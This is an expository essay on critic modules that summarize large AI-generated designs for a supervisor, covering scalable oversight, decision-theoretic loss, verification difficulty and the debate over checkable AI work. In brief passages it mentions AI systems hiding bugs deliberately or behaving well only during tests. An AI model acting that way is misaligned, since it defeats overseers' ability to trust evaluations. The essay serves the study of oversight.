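# Critic modules that summarize large machine-made designs for a supervisor

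## What critics do when a machine-made design is too large to read

In the oversight of AI systems, a critic is an evaluator that reads a large machine-made design and returns a much shorter assessment, which may be a number, a verdict, a list of flaws or a summary. The assessment goes to a supervisor, the person or agent that decides whether to accept the design, reject it or send it back for revision. The design may be a program, a plan, a proof, a circuit or a long report, and the automated system that produces it is called the generator.

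Critics are useful when a generator produces more than the people responsible for the result can read. They reduce that output to something short enough to act on. They are part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let supervisors judge work they could not judge unaided. Some critics are trained models, and others are programs an engineer wrote by hand, such as a script that adds up the price of every part in a circuit.

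### From request to decision

In a hypothetical case, the director of a group of six hospitals wants a program to schedule operating theatres and describes what she needs in conversation. An analyst or the generator turns the conversation into a specification, a written statement of what the program must do. Two of its requirements are that no surgeon may be scheduled in two rooms at once and that the program must cost less than $400,000 a year to run. The generator then writes the program, which has a million lines of code in 1,000 modules, self-contained parts that each do one job, such as cancelling a booking.

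The director does not read code, and the two engineers who advise her cannot read this much of it. Four critics read it instead.

| Kind of assessment | What the director receives | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | A running cost of $380,000 a year, probably between $300,000 and $520,000 | Whether the program works |
| Constraint check | A failure: a surgeon with posts at two hospitals can appear in two rooms at once | Anything outside the stated requirement |
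| Critique | Cancelling an operation leaves the anaesthetist booked, with the place in the code | How many other flaws there are |
| Summary | Two pages on how the program assigns rooms and handles emergencies | Whatever the two pages omit |

A constraint check tests whether the whole design satisfies a stated requirement, and a critique describes a particular flaw in words. Because the critique gives the flaw's location, an engineer can open the module, read about sixty lines and confirm the fault. This is a spot check, a direct look at a small part of the design. The director sends the program back with two faults to repair, the generator delivers a second version, and the critics run again. The second version passes the constraint check and doesn't draw the same critique, so she accepts it.

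The supervisor's decision rests almost entirely on the critics' assessments, so errors in them can lead her to the wrong decision. A critic can miss a real flaw or raise a false alarm by reporting one that doesn't exist. False alarms are usually less harmful here, because an engineer opens the flagged module and finds nothing wrong. After a miss, nobody has a reason to look, so only a random spot check could catch the flaw.

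Machine learning has an older and quite different use of the word. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, "actor-critic" methods train two components together. The actor picks actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the present state *s*, a quantity known as the value function:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards, E is the expected value, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step the training algorithm compares the critic's estimate with what happened by computing δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. If δ is positive, things went better than the critic predicted, and the algorithm makes the action more likely in future; if δ is negative, it makes the action less likely.

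In reinforcement learning, a critic gives the training algorithm one number per state, which predicts a reward that someone has already defined. A design critic examines a whole design, often after the generator has finished, and informs a decision about it. It may return words, and it need not involve learning. A developer may also use a design critic's scores as the generator's reward. The scores then help define what the generator is trained to produce, whereas the critic in reinforcement learning only predicts how much reward will follow.

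### Why the supervisor cannot simply read the design

The hospital director thinks in terms of patients, money and risk when deciding on a program that consists of instructions about records, queues and time stamps. The abstraction gap is the difference between the detail in a design and the terms used to make the decision. Its three causes are volume, interaction and vocabulary, and they need different remedies.

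Volume is the easiest problem to measure. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, reports that reviewers find fewer defects as the amount of code grows. It recommends reviewing fewer than 500 lines an hour and about 200 lines per review, with a maximum of 400. A post on the blog mikeconley.ca, apparently quoting the same study, says that reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found defects at a below-average rate in 87% of cases. At 500 lines an hour, one engineer would need 2,000 hours, or fifty forty-hour weeks, to review a million lines. In portions of 400 lines, that is 2,500 separate reviews. These rates describe ordinary human code review and may not carry over exactly to machine-written programs, but even if reviewers could safely go three times as fast, the job would take one engineer about four months.

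Ten reviewers could finish the same program in five weeks, so an organization can handle volume alone by paying for more reviewers. Organizations may or may not do so when code starts to arrive faster, and there is now one detailed case. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues can review before it enters the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

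To estimate AI's effect on output, the researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and this one is "staggered" because people adopted the tools at different times. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the size of the effect remains uncertain, and different estimators gave noticeably different values. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

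Compared with early 2025, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. If the average length rose in proportion, each reviewer had about three and a half times as many lines to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
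| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

About half of all pull requests were still approved without comment. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. In effect, the company put critics between its generators and its engineers, though no one seems to have planned this as a system of oversight.

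The researchers looked for signs that quality had suffered and found no sudden decline. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in. These measures are proxies for quality, used because they are easier to obtain, and the researchers point out that they miss latent defects, outages and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The review figures are also weaker evidence than the output figures, because they are a single company-wide trend that the researchers describe but do not model as an effect of AI. The company was also a favourable site, with no cap on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories.

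Public projects show a related pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and development on GitHub. People consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI authorship. The rate for AI pull requests was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, and it fell below 30% for accounts that operate fleets of agents. Since early 2024, reviewers' comments per thousand lines have dropped by about half on both human-written and AI-written changes. This drop suggests that reviewers may be paying less attention, but cleaner code could also explain it.

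The two studies disagree on one point that bears on the cause. In the company, an AI-labelled change was no less likely to get a human review than another change by the same author in the same month, and it drew about 9% more comments once the researchers adjusted for its size. The reviewers there had too much to review overall, and were not letting code through because a machine wrote it.

Conflicts between parts are harder to handle by adding reviewers. Two parts of a design can each be correct alone but wrong together, as when one module of the theatre program stores times in local time and another reads them as universal time. A design with *n* parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so doubling the program's length doubles the reading time but roughly quadruples the number of pairs. For 1,000 modules there are 499,500 pairs, and at one minute a pair a reviewer would need more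 than 8,000 hours, or about four working years. There are also over 166 million groups of three modules.

Dividing the work also leaves most pairs of modules unreviewed. If ten reviewers each take 100 modules, every reviewer sees both modules in 4,950 pairs, or 49,500 for the whole team. The remaining 450,000 pairs, nine in ten, are split between two reviewers, so nobody considers those modules together even though each is read carefully. This is an upper bound on the number of pairs that could cause trouble, because good engineers arrange a design so that most modules never interact and the rest do so only through narrow, documented interfaces. But someone has to check that the whole program follows this arrangement, which cannot be done by reading any single module.

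A design can also be short and still be of no use to the person deciding. Fifty bytes of machine code fit on one line, but a manager who reads them learns nothing about whether to install the program. The description of a folded protein lists the positions of atoms, while the decision depends on whether the molecule binds to its target and whether it harms the patient. More reading time doesn't solve this problem of vocabulary. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) includes both examples in a list of outcomes that people find hard to evaluate, classing machine code as extremely technical and a folded protein as highly complex. The list also includes the internal activations of a neural network, which have too many dimensions, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come late. A critic that translates a design into familiar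 terms helps with the protein, but for the gene it would have to predict effects over years, and nobody can check that prediction at the time of the decision.

Different critics address different reasons that a large design is hard to review. A cost estimate gives a supervisor who doesn't know the design's vocabulary a figure in dollars instead of code, but it doesn't reveal conflicts between modules. A constraint check can catch an interaction that someone reviewing modules one at a time would miss, but only if somebody wrote down the requirement it violates. A summary reduces the amount to read, but if it omits one of two conflicting details, the supervisor may not see the conflict.

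### When the supervisor is an agent

A language model could read the design in a person's place. Language models read far faster than people, know machine code and do not tire after an hour. A model could also make the decision itself or manage a team of other agents on a person's behalf. Measurements from 2026 suggest that a model supervisor is also limited in how much material it can handle, though its limit is much higher than a person's and varies a good deal between models.

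Models read text as tokens, which are pieces of a word or symbol, and a model's context window is the most tokens it can take in. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Tasks included finding scattered facts, combining them, answering questions and understanding code. For each ability, the researchers averaged the score across input lengths, weighting each interval by its width, and compared the average up to 128,000 tokens with the average up to a million. The overall score was on average 24.3% lower over the longer range. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode lost the most, 60.5%.

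These percentages understate the loss at a full million tokens because they compare cumulative averages, which still include the easy short inputs, and because one of the three parts of the overall score does not vary with length. However, when a model's window was too small for a test, the middle of the text was cut out, so some of the largest losses come from text missing from the model's input.

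The losses also depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3 on retrieval, where a model must find particular items in a long text, and from 74.9 to 30.5 on question answering, but it still scored about 98 on learning from examples in the prompt over the longer range. For many models, code understanding declined less than retrieval did. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to supervise programs, although the code tests involve only multiple-choice questions about a repository or writing a single patch, not judging whether a whole program is fit to use. At about ten tokens a line, the million-line theatre program would also come to ten million tokens, ten times the longest input that Huang and colleagues tried.

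Even a supervisor that returns only "accept", "reject" or "revise" must find the evidence for its answer. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a limited set of answers, on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. Two general language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens. All three did worst when the decisive sentence was near the middle of the text, so the chance of missing a flaw may depend on where it is in the file.

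Long inputs can increase false alarms as well as misses. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. For most models, much of the loss came from fabrication, meaning confident answers about things that do not appear in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3.4% of questions about such things at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000. One of the 26 models showed no loss, so accuracy commonly declines with length but does not have to.

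Opening files one at a time, as an engineer would, helps an agent, but what it finds accumulates in its context. *LOCA-bench* (2026) measured agents that use tools to explore environments of adjustable size. Most models completed more than 70% of tasks at 8,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 96%, but accuracy dropped quickly as the environments grew. When material exceeded the context window, the system discarded the earliest part and the agents had to fetch it again. If an agent instead splits a program among copies of itself, most pairs of modules are divided between two readers, as with the ten reviewers.

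The strongest models in these tests lost the least performance, and the size at which a design becomes too large to read will probably keep rising. A supervising agent may be able to read designs well below that size without critics. But the generators are improving too, and the measurements give no evidence that agents' ability to read designs will improve faster than generators' ability to produce larger ones. Even if an agent can read a design quickly, someone still has to explain the result in terms that the person responsible for the decision understands.

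### Where the idea came from

Researchers proposed this arrangement before generators could produce work this large. In 2018 Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wanted to train systems on tasks for which nobody can write down a measure of success. They started from reward modeling, in which a user gives feedback on what an agent does, a second model learns from that feedback to predict what the user would approve of, and the predictions serve as the agent's reward. The method works only if the user can tell a good outcome from a bad one.

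Recursive reward modeling is a proposal to apply reward modeling to itself for tasks the user cannot evaluate alone. The first agent, A₁, learns from the user's own feedback on a task that the user can judge. At each later step *k*, the previous agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate the outcomes of the new agent Aₖ, and the user's feedback trains Aₖ. Aₖ₋₁ may provide background information, summarize a large body of data, interpret what is going on inside Aₖ, or solve a smaller problem that the user has separated out. The agents may learn one after another or all together, and they may be copies of one model in different roles.

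The paper's main illustration is an agent that learns to write a fantasy novel. Judging each draft directly would be slow and expensive, since the user would have to read the whole book. Instead, an assistant summarizes the plot, checks spelling and grammar, describes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, since it concerns one aspect of the book and produces far less text, and most educated people could do it. The assistant therefore also learns by reward modeling, from feedback that a person can give. The novelist corresponds to the generator of a design, the assistant to several critics, and the user to the supervisor. In a second example, an agent writes a research paper and another reviews whether the experiments were sound, whether the paper is clear and whether the findings are new.

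The scheme assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, which may hold for some designs and fail for others. Leike and colleagues named two further weak points. The first is that the partial checks may not cover the whole judgment, and training can push any unchecked aspect of the work in any direction. A novel could pass checks on plot, grammar, character and flow and still be a close copy of an existing book, since none of those checks tests for copying. The researchers suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the division leaves out, but these agents could also miss something. The second weak point is that a mistake by one agent can distort the feedback that trains the next, and the researchers left open whether such errors grow along the chain or die out. They also acknowledged that the user's share of the work shrinks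 and becomes coarser at each step, until most of the judgment consists of trust in the assistants.

Their scheme is about training. The engineer K. Eric Drexler came to a similar structure from the side of use, by asking what an automated design service would have to do for a client. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, devotes its section 26 to the question and describes a stack of translations:

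- At the top, a conversational layer turns ordinary language, along with sketches, gestures and references to earlier designs, into an informal description of a concept, and turns concepts back into language.
- A second layer converts between informal concepts and a formal technical specification. Client and system refine the goals and constraints here over several rounds.
- At the core, the system formulates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the goals and constraints, including general ones that the client never thought to state.

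A shared library stores earlier designs in abstracted form so that the core can build on them. Candidates that pass screening and comparison with their rivals may go into use, and experience with them informs later designs.

In the hospital case, the director would work at the top layer and the million lines of code would exist only at the core. The important feature for critics is that translation runs in both directions. A request becomes more detailed on its way down, and on the way up the system has to turn a candidate's properties back into statements that the director can weigh. The scoring at the core is already critics' work, though Drexler does not use the word there. He argues that human engineers organize design work in the same general way. Since "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," the layers, in his view, only make explicit what any competent designer,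 human or machine, must do.

Drexler also treats human oversight as part of the design task rather than a brake on it, because a design that misses what the client wants has failed. He would give the client predictive models of what people approve and disapprove of, which would flag concerns the client overlooked, discard options with bad side effects, and report risks and possible failures. He concedes that good oversight of this kind is not enough. A service can give people exactly what they think they want and still do harm, and competition may reward designs for appealing to customers even when other designs would serve them better.

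Drexler's 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model* separates the roles more sharply. It argues against picturing advanced AI as one agent that forms its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out, and proposes a division of labour instead. Generative models produce many different plans on request, most of which are discarded. Diverse critics help people compare the plans and choose among them. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitoring guides revisions. Because other systems must act on a plan, it has to leave the system that made it, so critics always have something to examine. A poor explanation is by itself a good reason to reject a plan.

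One reader who commented on the essay thought the arrangement too slow to compete with a single agent, and asked what it adds to the familiar practice of giving an organization AI tools. The same reader worried that even if every part of the system behaves well, competition for a larger budget may make the budget itself the system's goal. Another replied that people could not check a plan with terabytes of machine instructions by themselves and would need other AI systems to do it, with perhaps ten to twenty times the computation. That figure is an offhand guess from a comment thread, but every extra critic does add computation because it has to process the design as well.

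Drexler says the essay describes roles, not the systems that fill them. One large model could write a plan, criticize it and carry it out under three different sets of instructions. This makes critics easy to set up but also weakens them, because a gap in the model's knowledge that caused a flaw in the plan may also cause the model to miss that flaw when it acts as critic. Drexler asks for evaluators that are diverse and independent of one another, and giving one model separate instructions does not by itself provide that.

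## When a short assessment is enough for a decision

The hospital director has to accept the theatre program, reject it or send it back, and she can choose correctly without understanding the program. An assessment is enough if it leads her to the choice she would make with full knowledge of the program. If it sometimes leads her to a different one, decision theory provides a way to measure how much she loses.

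### The loss from deciding on an assessment

Let x be the full design and s the assessment that a critic returns. The average loss from deciding on s instead of x is

Loss = E[maxₐ u(a, x)] − E[maxₐ E[u(a, x) | s]]

Here a is an action, such as accepting the design. The utility u(a, x) measures how good the result is when the supervisor takes action a and the design is x. E is the expected value, an average over all the designs the generator might deliver, weighted by their probabilities, and maxₐ picks the action with the highest value. E[u(a, x) | s] is the average utility of an action over only the designs that could have led to the assessment s, again weighted by probability.

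In the first term, the supervisor knows each design fully and takes the best action for it. In the second, she has only the assessment, so she must take the same action for every design that would receive that assessment. The loss is zero if that action is the best one for all of them, even if she learns little else. An assessment's length therefore doesn't determine its loss, which is zero for a one-word verdict that is always right and can be large for a fifty-page summary that omits a fatal flaw.

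Suppose a design is sound with probability 0.9. Accepting it yields +10 if it is sound and −100 if it is flawed, and rejecting it yields 0. If the supervisor can tell which designs are sound, she accepts only those and gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. If she knows only the probability, accepting every design would yield 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so she rejects them all and gets 0.

Now she has a critic that raises a false alarm on 5% of sound designs and misses 20% of flawed ones. The probability that a design is sound and passes is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the probability that it is flawed and passes is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If she accepts whatever passes and rejects the rest, she gets 8.55 − 2 = 6.55. She loses 2.45 compared with full knowledge, 2 from accepting flawed designs and 0.45 from rejecting sound ones.

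If the critic misses 85.5% of flawed designs, the expected loss from those that pass is 8.55, which cancels the gain. The critic still provides some information, since it flags 14.5% of flawed designs and only 5% of sound ones, but not enough to improve the supervisor's decision. With 10 to gain and 100 to lose, the supervisor should accept a design only if the chance of a flaw is below 10/110, or about 9.1%. Before any assessment the chance is 10%. A pass from the critic that misses 20% of flawed designs lowers it to 2.3%, but a pass from the one that misses 85.5% lowers it only to the 9.1% threshold.

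A critic's value also depends on how harmful and how common flaws are. The table also includes a more cautious critic, which misses fewer flaws but raises more false alarms. Each figure is the average result when the supervisor makes the best decision she can with what she knows.

| Situation | No critic | Critic with 5% false alarms, 20% misses | Critic with 30% false alarms, 2% misses | Full knowledge |
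|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 designs flawed, a flaw costs 20 | 7 | 8.15 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 flawed, a flaw costs 100 | 0 | 6.55 | 6.10 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 flawed, a flaw costs 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 4.30 | 9 |
| Half flawed, a flaw costs 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 5 |

If a flaw costs 20, the supervisor does best to ignore the cautious critic and accept every design. The other critic is useless when a flaw costs 1,000, because the designs it approves still have a 2.3% chance of a flaw, which is too high. When one design in ten is flawed and a critic raises false alarms on 5% of sound designs, it is useful only if its miss rate is below 85.5 divided by the cost of a flaw. For a flaw that costs 1,000,000, it must miss fewer than about one in 11,700 flawed designs. To be 95% confident of this, a tester would have to see it catch about 35,000 known flaws in a row.

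These figures assume that the supervisor rejects a design after every alarm. If an engineer can inspect the place the critic flags and tell whether the flaw is real, the supervisor recovers the 0.45 she lost to false alarms in the original example. Her result rises from 6.55 to 7, minus the cost of inspections, though she still loses 2 to misses. Alarms occur on 12.5% of designs, so an inspection is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.45/0.125 = 3.6.

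### Why an assessment cannot beat full knowledge

If a critic works only from the design, the loss can be zero but never negative, since choosing the best action for each design separately cannot do worse than choosing one action for a group of them. The American mathematician David Blackwell published a far more general result in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). An "experiment" here is any source of signals about something unknown, so reading a design is one experiment and consulting a critic is another. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the theorem as three conditions on a pair of experiments, A and B. If one of them is true, all are:

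- B is a garbling of A, which means that someone who has the signal from A could produce the signal from B by a fixed rule, possibly with random noise added.
- Any strategy that a decision-maker could follow with B, she could also follow with A.
- Every decision-maker who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability does at least as well with A as with B, whatever her goals and prior beliefs.

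An assessment that a critic computes from a design is a garbling of the design, so it cannot be more useful than full knowledge of the design for any supervisor or any decision. Its benefit is the attention it saves. An engineer would need 2,000 hours to read the theatre program, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. In the original example, full knowledge is worth 2.45 more than the critic's assessment, on a scale where accepting a sound program is worth 10. Reading would therefore pay for itself only if accepting a sound program were worth more than about $816,000, and only if the engineer found every flaw.

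Blackwell assumes a decision-maker who understands everything she sees without effort. A director can't absorb a million lines of code that way, so a two-page summary may well lead her to a better decision than the code itself would. A critic can also use facts from outside the design. For example, a program's running cost depends on the price of computing, which is not in the code, so a good cost estimate can be useful even to someone who knows every line.

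The theorem also explains why neither critic in the table is better in every row. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if B is not a garbling of A, B is strictly better for at least one decision. When there are only two possibilities, such as sound and flawed, the comparison depends on the two kinds of error, according to *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953). If two critics both do better than chance, the one with fewer misses and fewer false alarms is better for every decision. If one has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms, a supervisor may have to know how harmful a flaw would be before she can choose between them.

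### Showing a flaw and showing that there is none

A critic can show that the theatre program double-books surgeons by giving one sequence of bookings that makes it happen, but to show that it never does, the critic must account for every possible sequence. A program with only 50 yes-or-no settings has about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 36 years. Random tests take less time but establish less. If 3,000 of them find no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs of the kind tested. The program could still fail on a rare combination of settings.

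For the same reason, people are better at confirming flaws than at finding them. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike considers a language model that writes an entire code base. He says people are not good at finding all the bugs in code, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real.

A confirmed critique is strong evidence against a design, but a critic's failure to find flaws is strong evidence for the design only if the critic rarely misses them. A generator can repair each flaw the critic reports and resubmit the design until the critic reports none. The design may be much better by then, but the supervisor still doesn't know whether it contains flaws of a kind the critic cannot detect.

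Engineers can sometimes show that a program lacks a particular flaw. A program with no loops or recursion must eventually stop, and an engineer can confirm this at a glance. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, though only those that the specification covers. Other flaws have no short demonstration, such as high maintenance costs in five years, which nobody can trace to a single line of the program.

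### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

The usefulness of critics depends partly on how hard it is to judge a design compared with producing one. Leike and colleagues based recursive reward modeling on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome takes less labor, less effort or fewer insights than producing the right behavior. They made an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. An engineer who asks whether a bridge is safe and is told only "yes" may have to work the answer out again to check it. They expected the assumption to hold once the user also asks for an explanation, because judging an explanation is typically easier than producing one. Likewise, a supervisor has something to check when a critique names a place in the code, but not when the critic returns only a verdict of "sound".

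To support the assumption, the researchers used an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how the computing effort for a problem grows with its size. They credit the analogy to a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving and others on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Their example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a round trip through a network of towns that visits each town exactly once. For 30 towns there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible orders, and known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case. Checking a proposed trip is quick because it only requires confirming that the 30 roads exist and that each town appears once.

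Problems like this belong to a class called NP. If the answer is yes, there is short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but not quick to find. The generator has to find a design x that passes the test φ, written ∃x φ(x) in logical notation, while the supervisor only has to apply the test to that design.

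Many requirements also contain the words "for every". A scheduling program has to work for every sequence of bookings. In notation, this is ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning there is a program x that, for every sequence y, handles y correctly. The supervisor cannot try every y. With recursive reward modeling, one agent proposes x, an assistant responds with a particular y, and the supervisor judges only that case. More agents allow more alternations between "there is" and "for every". Leike and colleagues noted that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations, and suggested that the method might therefore cover a very general range of tasks.

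The analogy supports a weaker conclusion when the critic is real. Seeing x handle one y correctly shows the supervisor that x is sound only if the critic would have found a failing y had one existed. The theory assumes that both players are perfect, but trained critics miss things. The checks are also quick only if the quantifiers range over things of limited size and φ can be computed in polynomial time. Many mathematical statements are about all whole numbers, so the method cannot always combine wide range with quick checks. Complexity classes describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with size, which may reveal little about one particular design. Many goals, such as a good novel or a fair waiting list, have no formal test φ, and the human judgment used instead can be wrong.

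The researcher John Wentworth raised a further objection in 2022. By definition, NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ supports only the claim that finding a solution can be harder than checking it when checking is easy. It does not show that checking is easy in general. Wentworth gave the example that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

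A supervisor does not usually need such an algorithm, because she can send back any program that she can't clearly see will stop. Evidence supplied with a design can also make it much easier to check. An ordinary computer can easily multiply two 300-digit primes, but it has no known way to confirm in a practical time that the result is a product of exactly two primes, since that would require factoring it. If the number's maker also supplies the two primes, the check takes a moment. Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest for designs without evidence, such as finished code with no tests or explanation. It is weaker if the supervisor can insist on evidence, though she may then have to reject some good designs that have none. She can also mistakenly accept code that looks clearly correct but contains errors.

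Everyday tasks vary just as much in how hard they are to check, as Wei shows in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that takes one sentence to propose would take years to test. Wei adds that preparation can make checking faster. Once somebody has written thorough tests for a programming problem, those tests can quickly check any number of solutions. Any layperson can see whether the features of a large website work, so Wei counts such sites among the easy cases, but a visitor cannot see whether the site stores passwords safely.

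### The dispute over what people can check

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) denies that people could check the AI outputs that matter most. He means "pivotal acts", single achievements large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His first main reason is that an output takes effect through the real world, which people do not fully understand, so they cannot tell from inspecting the output whether the consequences will be good. His second is that a plan people could not have made themselves must use facts they don't know, so they cannot work out all its results from their own knowledge. He thinks an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in the field those plans cover.

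The argument from consequences is strong for designs whose value depends on poorly understood surroundings, such as a new gene for release into the wild or a plan for reorganizing an economy. It hardly applies to a mathematical proof, or to whether a circuit computes a stated function, because correctness in these cases doesn't depend on what happens in the world afterwards.

The argument from knowledge is less convincing as a general rule. Mathematicians can follow proofs they would never have found. Yudkowsky also asks for an understanding of all of a plan's effects, which is more than a supervisor needs to choose the right action. His own example is an air conditioner design shown to people in the thirteenth century. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. But by building one and feeling the air, they could learn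 that it cools, which they could not have learned from inspecting the design.

A trial does not help if one failure is irreversible, which is the situation Yudkowsky has in mind. The earlier figures strengthen his case. If a flaw causes a loss of 1,000,000, a critic that misses more than one flawed design in 11,700 is worthless, and nobody could confirm that it does better by watching it catch 35,000 flaws in plans of a kind that has never existed. A short assessment of a new, irreversible and potentially catastrophic design would need to be more reliable than its supervisor can confirm.

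Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls the claim that people couldn't verify such work "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in practical research and development checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives no examples, and warns that he states most of his disagreements without argument. He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advances in alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. People would then have to check a long series of separate results instead of one enormous plan.

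Experience in research and development supports Christiano's view for results that others can test, especially when the researchers are honest and a missed error does little harm beyond needing correction. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because companies and scientists tend to choose problems whose results they can check, and we can learn little from their record about the problems they avoided. Peer reviewers also miss many errors, which is acceptable when each error does little harm but not when one could be catastrophic.

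Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes two ways of evaluating work. A person can examine the output itself, for instance by reading a string theory textbook and trying to follow its claims, or examine the process that produced it, for instance by considering the authors' reputation and the peer review. Most real evaluations combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a review of an employee's code would catch innocent mistakes but not deliberately hidden bugs. The review can still be good enough if there is separate evidence that the employee is not trying to hide anything.

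Evidence about the process changes one term in the loss formula, the probability that a design is sound before a critic examines it. If a generator's record shows that 99% of its designs are sound, accepting everything in the original example yields 8.9, and using the critic with a 20% miss rate raises this only to about 9.2. But a record on small designs may not predict performance on large ones. Carlsmith suggests studying how AI systems generalize, for example by training one on the easiest problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still check. The results would be misleading if the system deliberately behaved well during the tests.

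People can also fail to evaluate the output when they don't know enough to use the help they get. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could judge new string theory research, even if they divided the work into small parts and listened to AI systems debate it. He adds that work at the level of the best human experts should be substantially easier to evaluate than work far beyond it.

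He divides fields of research into three groups by how people evaluate the work:

- In "number go up" fields, the main question is whether a precise measurement improved, such as how accurately a model predicts text.
- In "normal science", people use experiments, predictions and mathematics to judge a result, as in physics and biology. He thinks humanity has a fairly strong record of doing this.
- In "conceptual research", such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing. Here he considers the record much weaker, with disagreements that last and are hard to settle.

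A question belongs in the last group if no test is available when someone has to evaluate the answer. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research in this sense, because other scientists could check it with mathematics and observation. Christiano's claim fits the first two groups well. Yudkowsky's argument from consequences is strongest in the last group, where people must judge a plan before they can see what it does.

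Alignment research contains work of all these kinds. Researchers at Anthropic studied ten ways a model can misbehave, such as deferring to a user's stated belief over the truth, and defined a scoring metric for each. These scores are proxies for good behavior, and they make progress easy to measure. Arguments that a powerful new system is safe are harder to evaluate because they combine many kinds of evidence about situations that have not yet arisen. Replying to Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong, one reader contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, which people can ultimately judge by objective results such as revenue. The reader adds that developers can recover from a capability failure and try again, but may not get another chance after an alignment failure.

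Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic about questions of this kind in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear evaluation criteria and people judge it in systematically flawed ways, and they argue that alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research could then contain systematic errors that nobody detects and lead to convincing but badly mistaken conclusions about safety, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They do not measure how often this happens. But if people make the same error each time, neither the supervisor nor a critic trained on human judgments can be expected to notice it, and the critic's miss rate for that error could be close to 100%.

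A timer can show whether the theatre program produces a day's schedule within ten seconds, and a constraint check can look for double-booked surgeons. A three-month trial at one hospital would show whether operations start on time. But the director and her colleagues will have to settle by discussion whether a program should decide which patients wait longest.

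## Rough estimates of cost and performance

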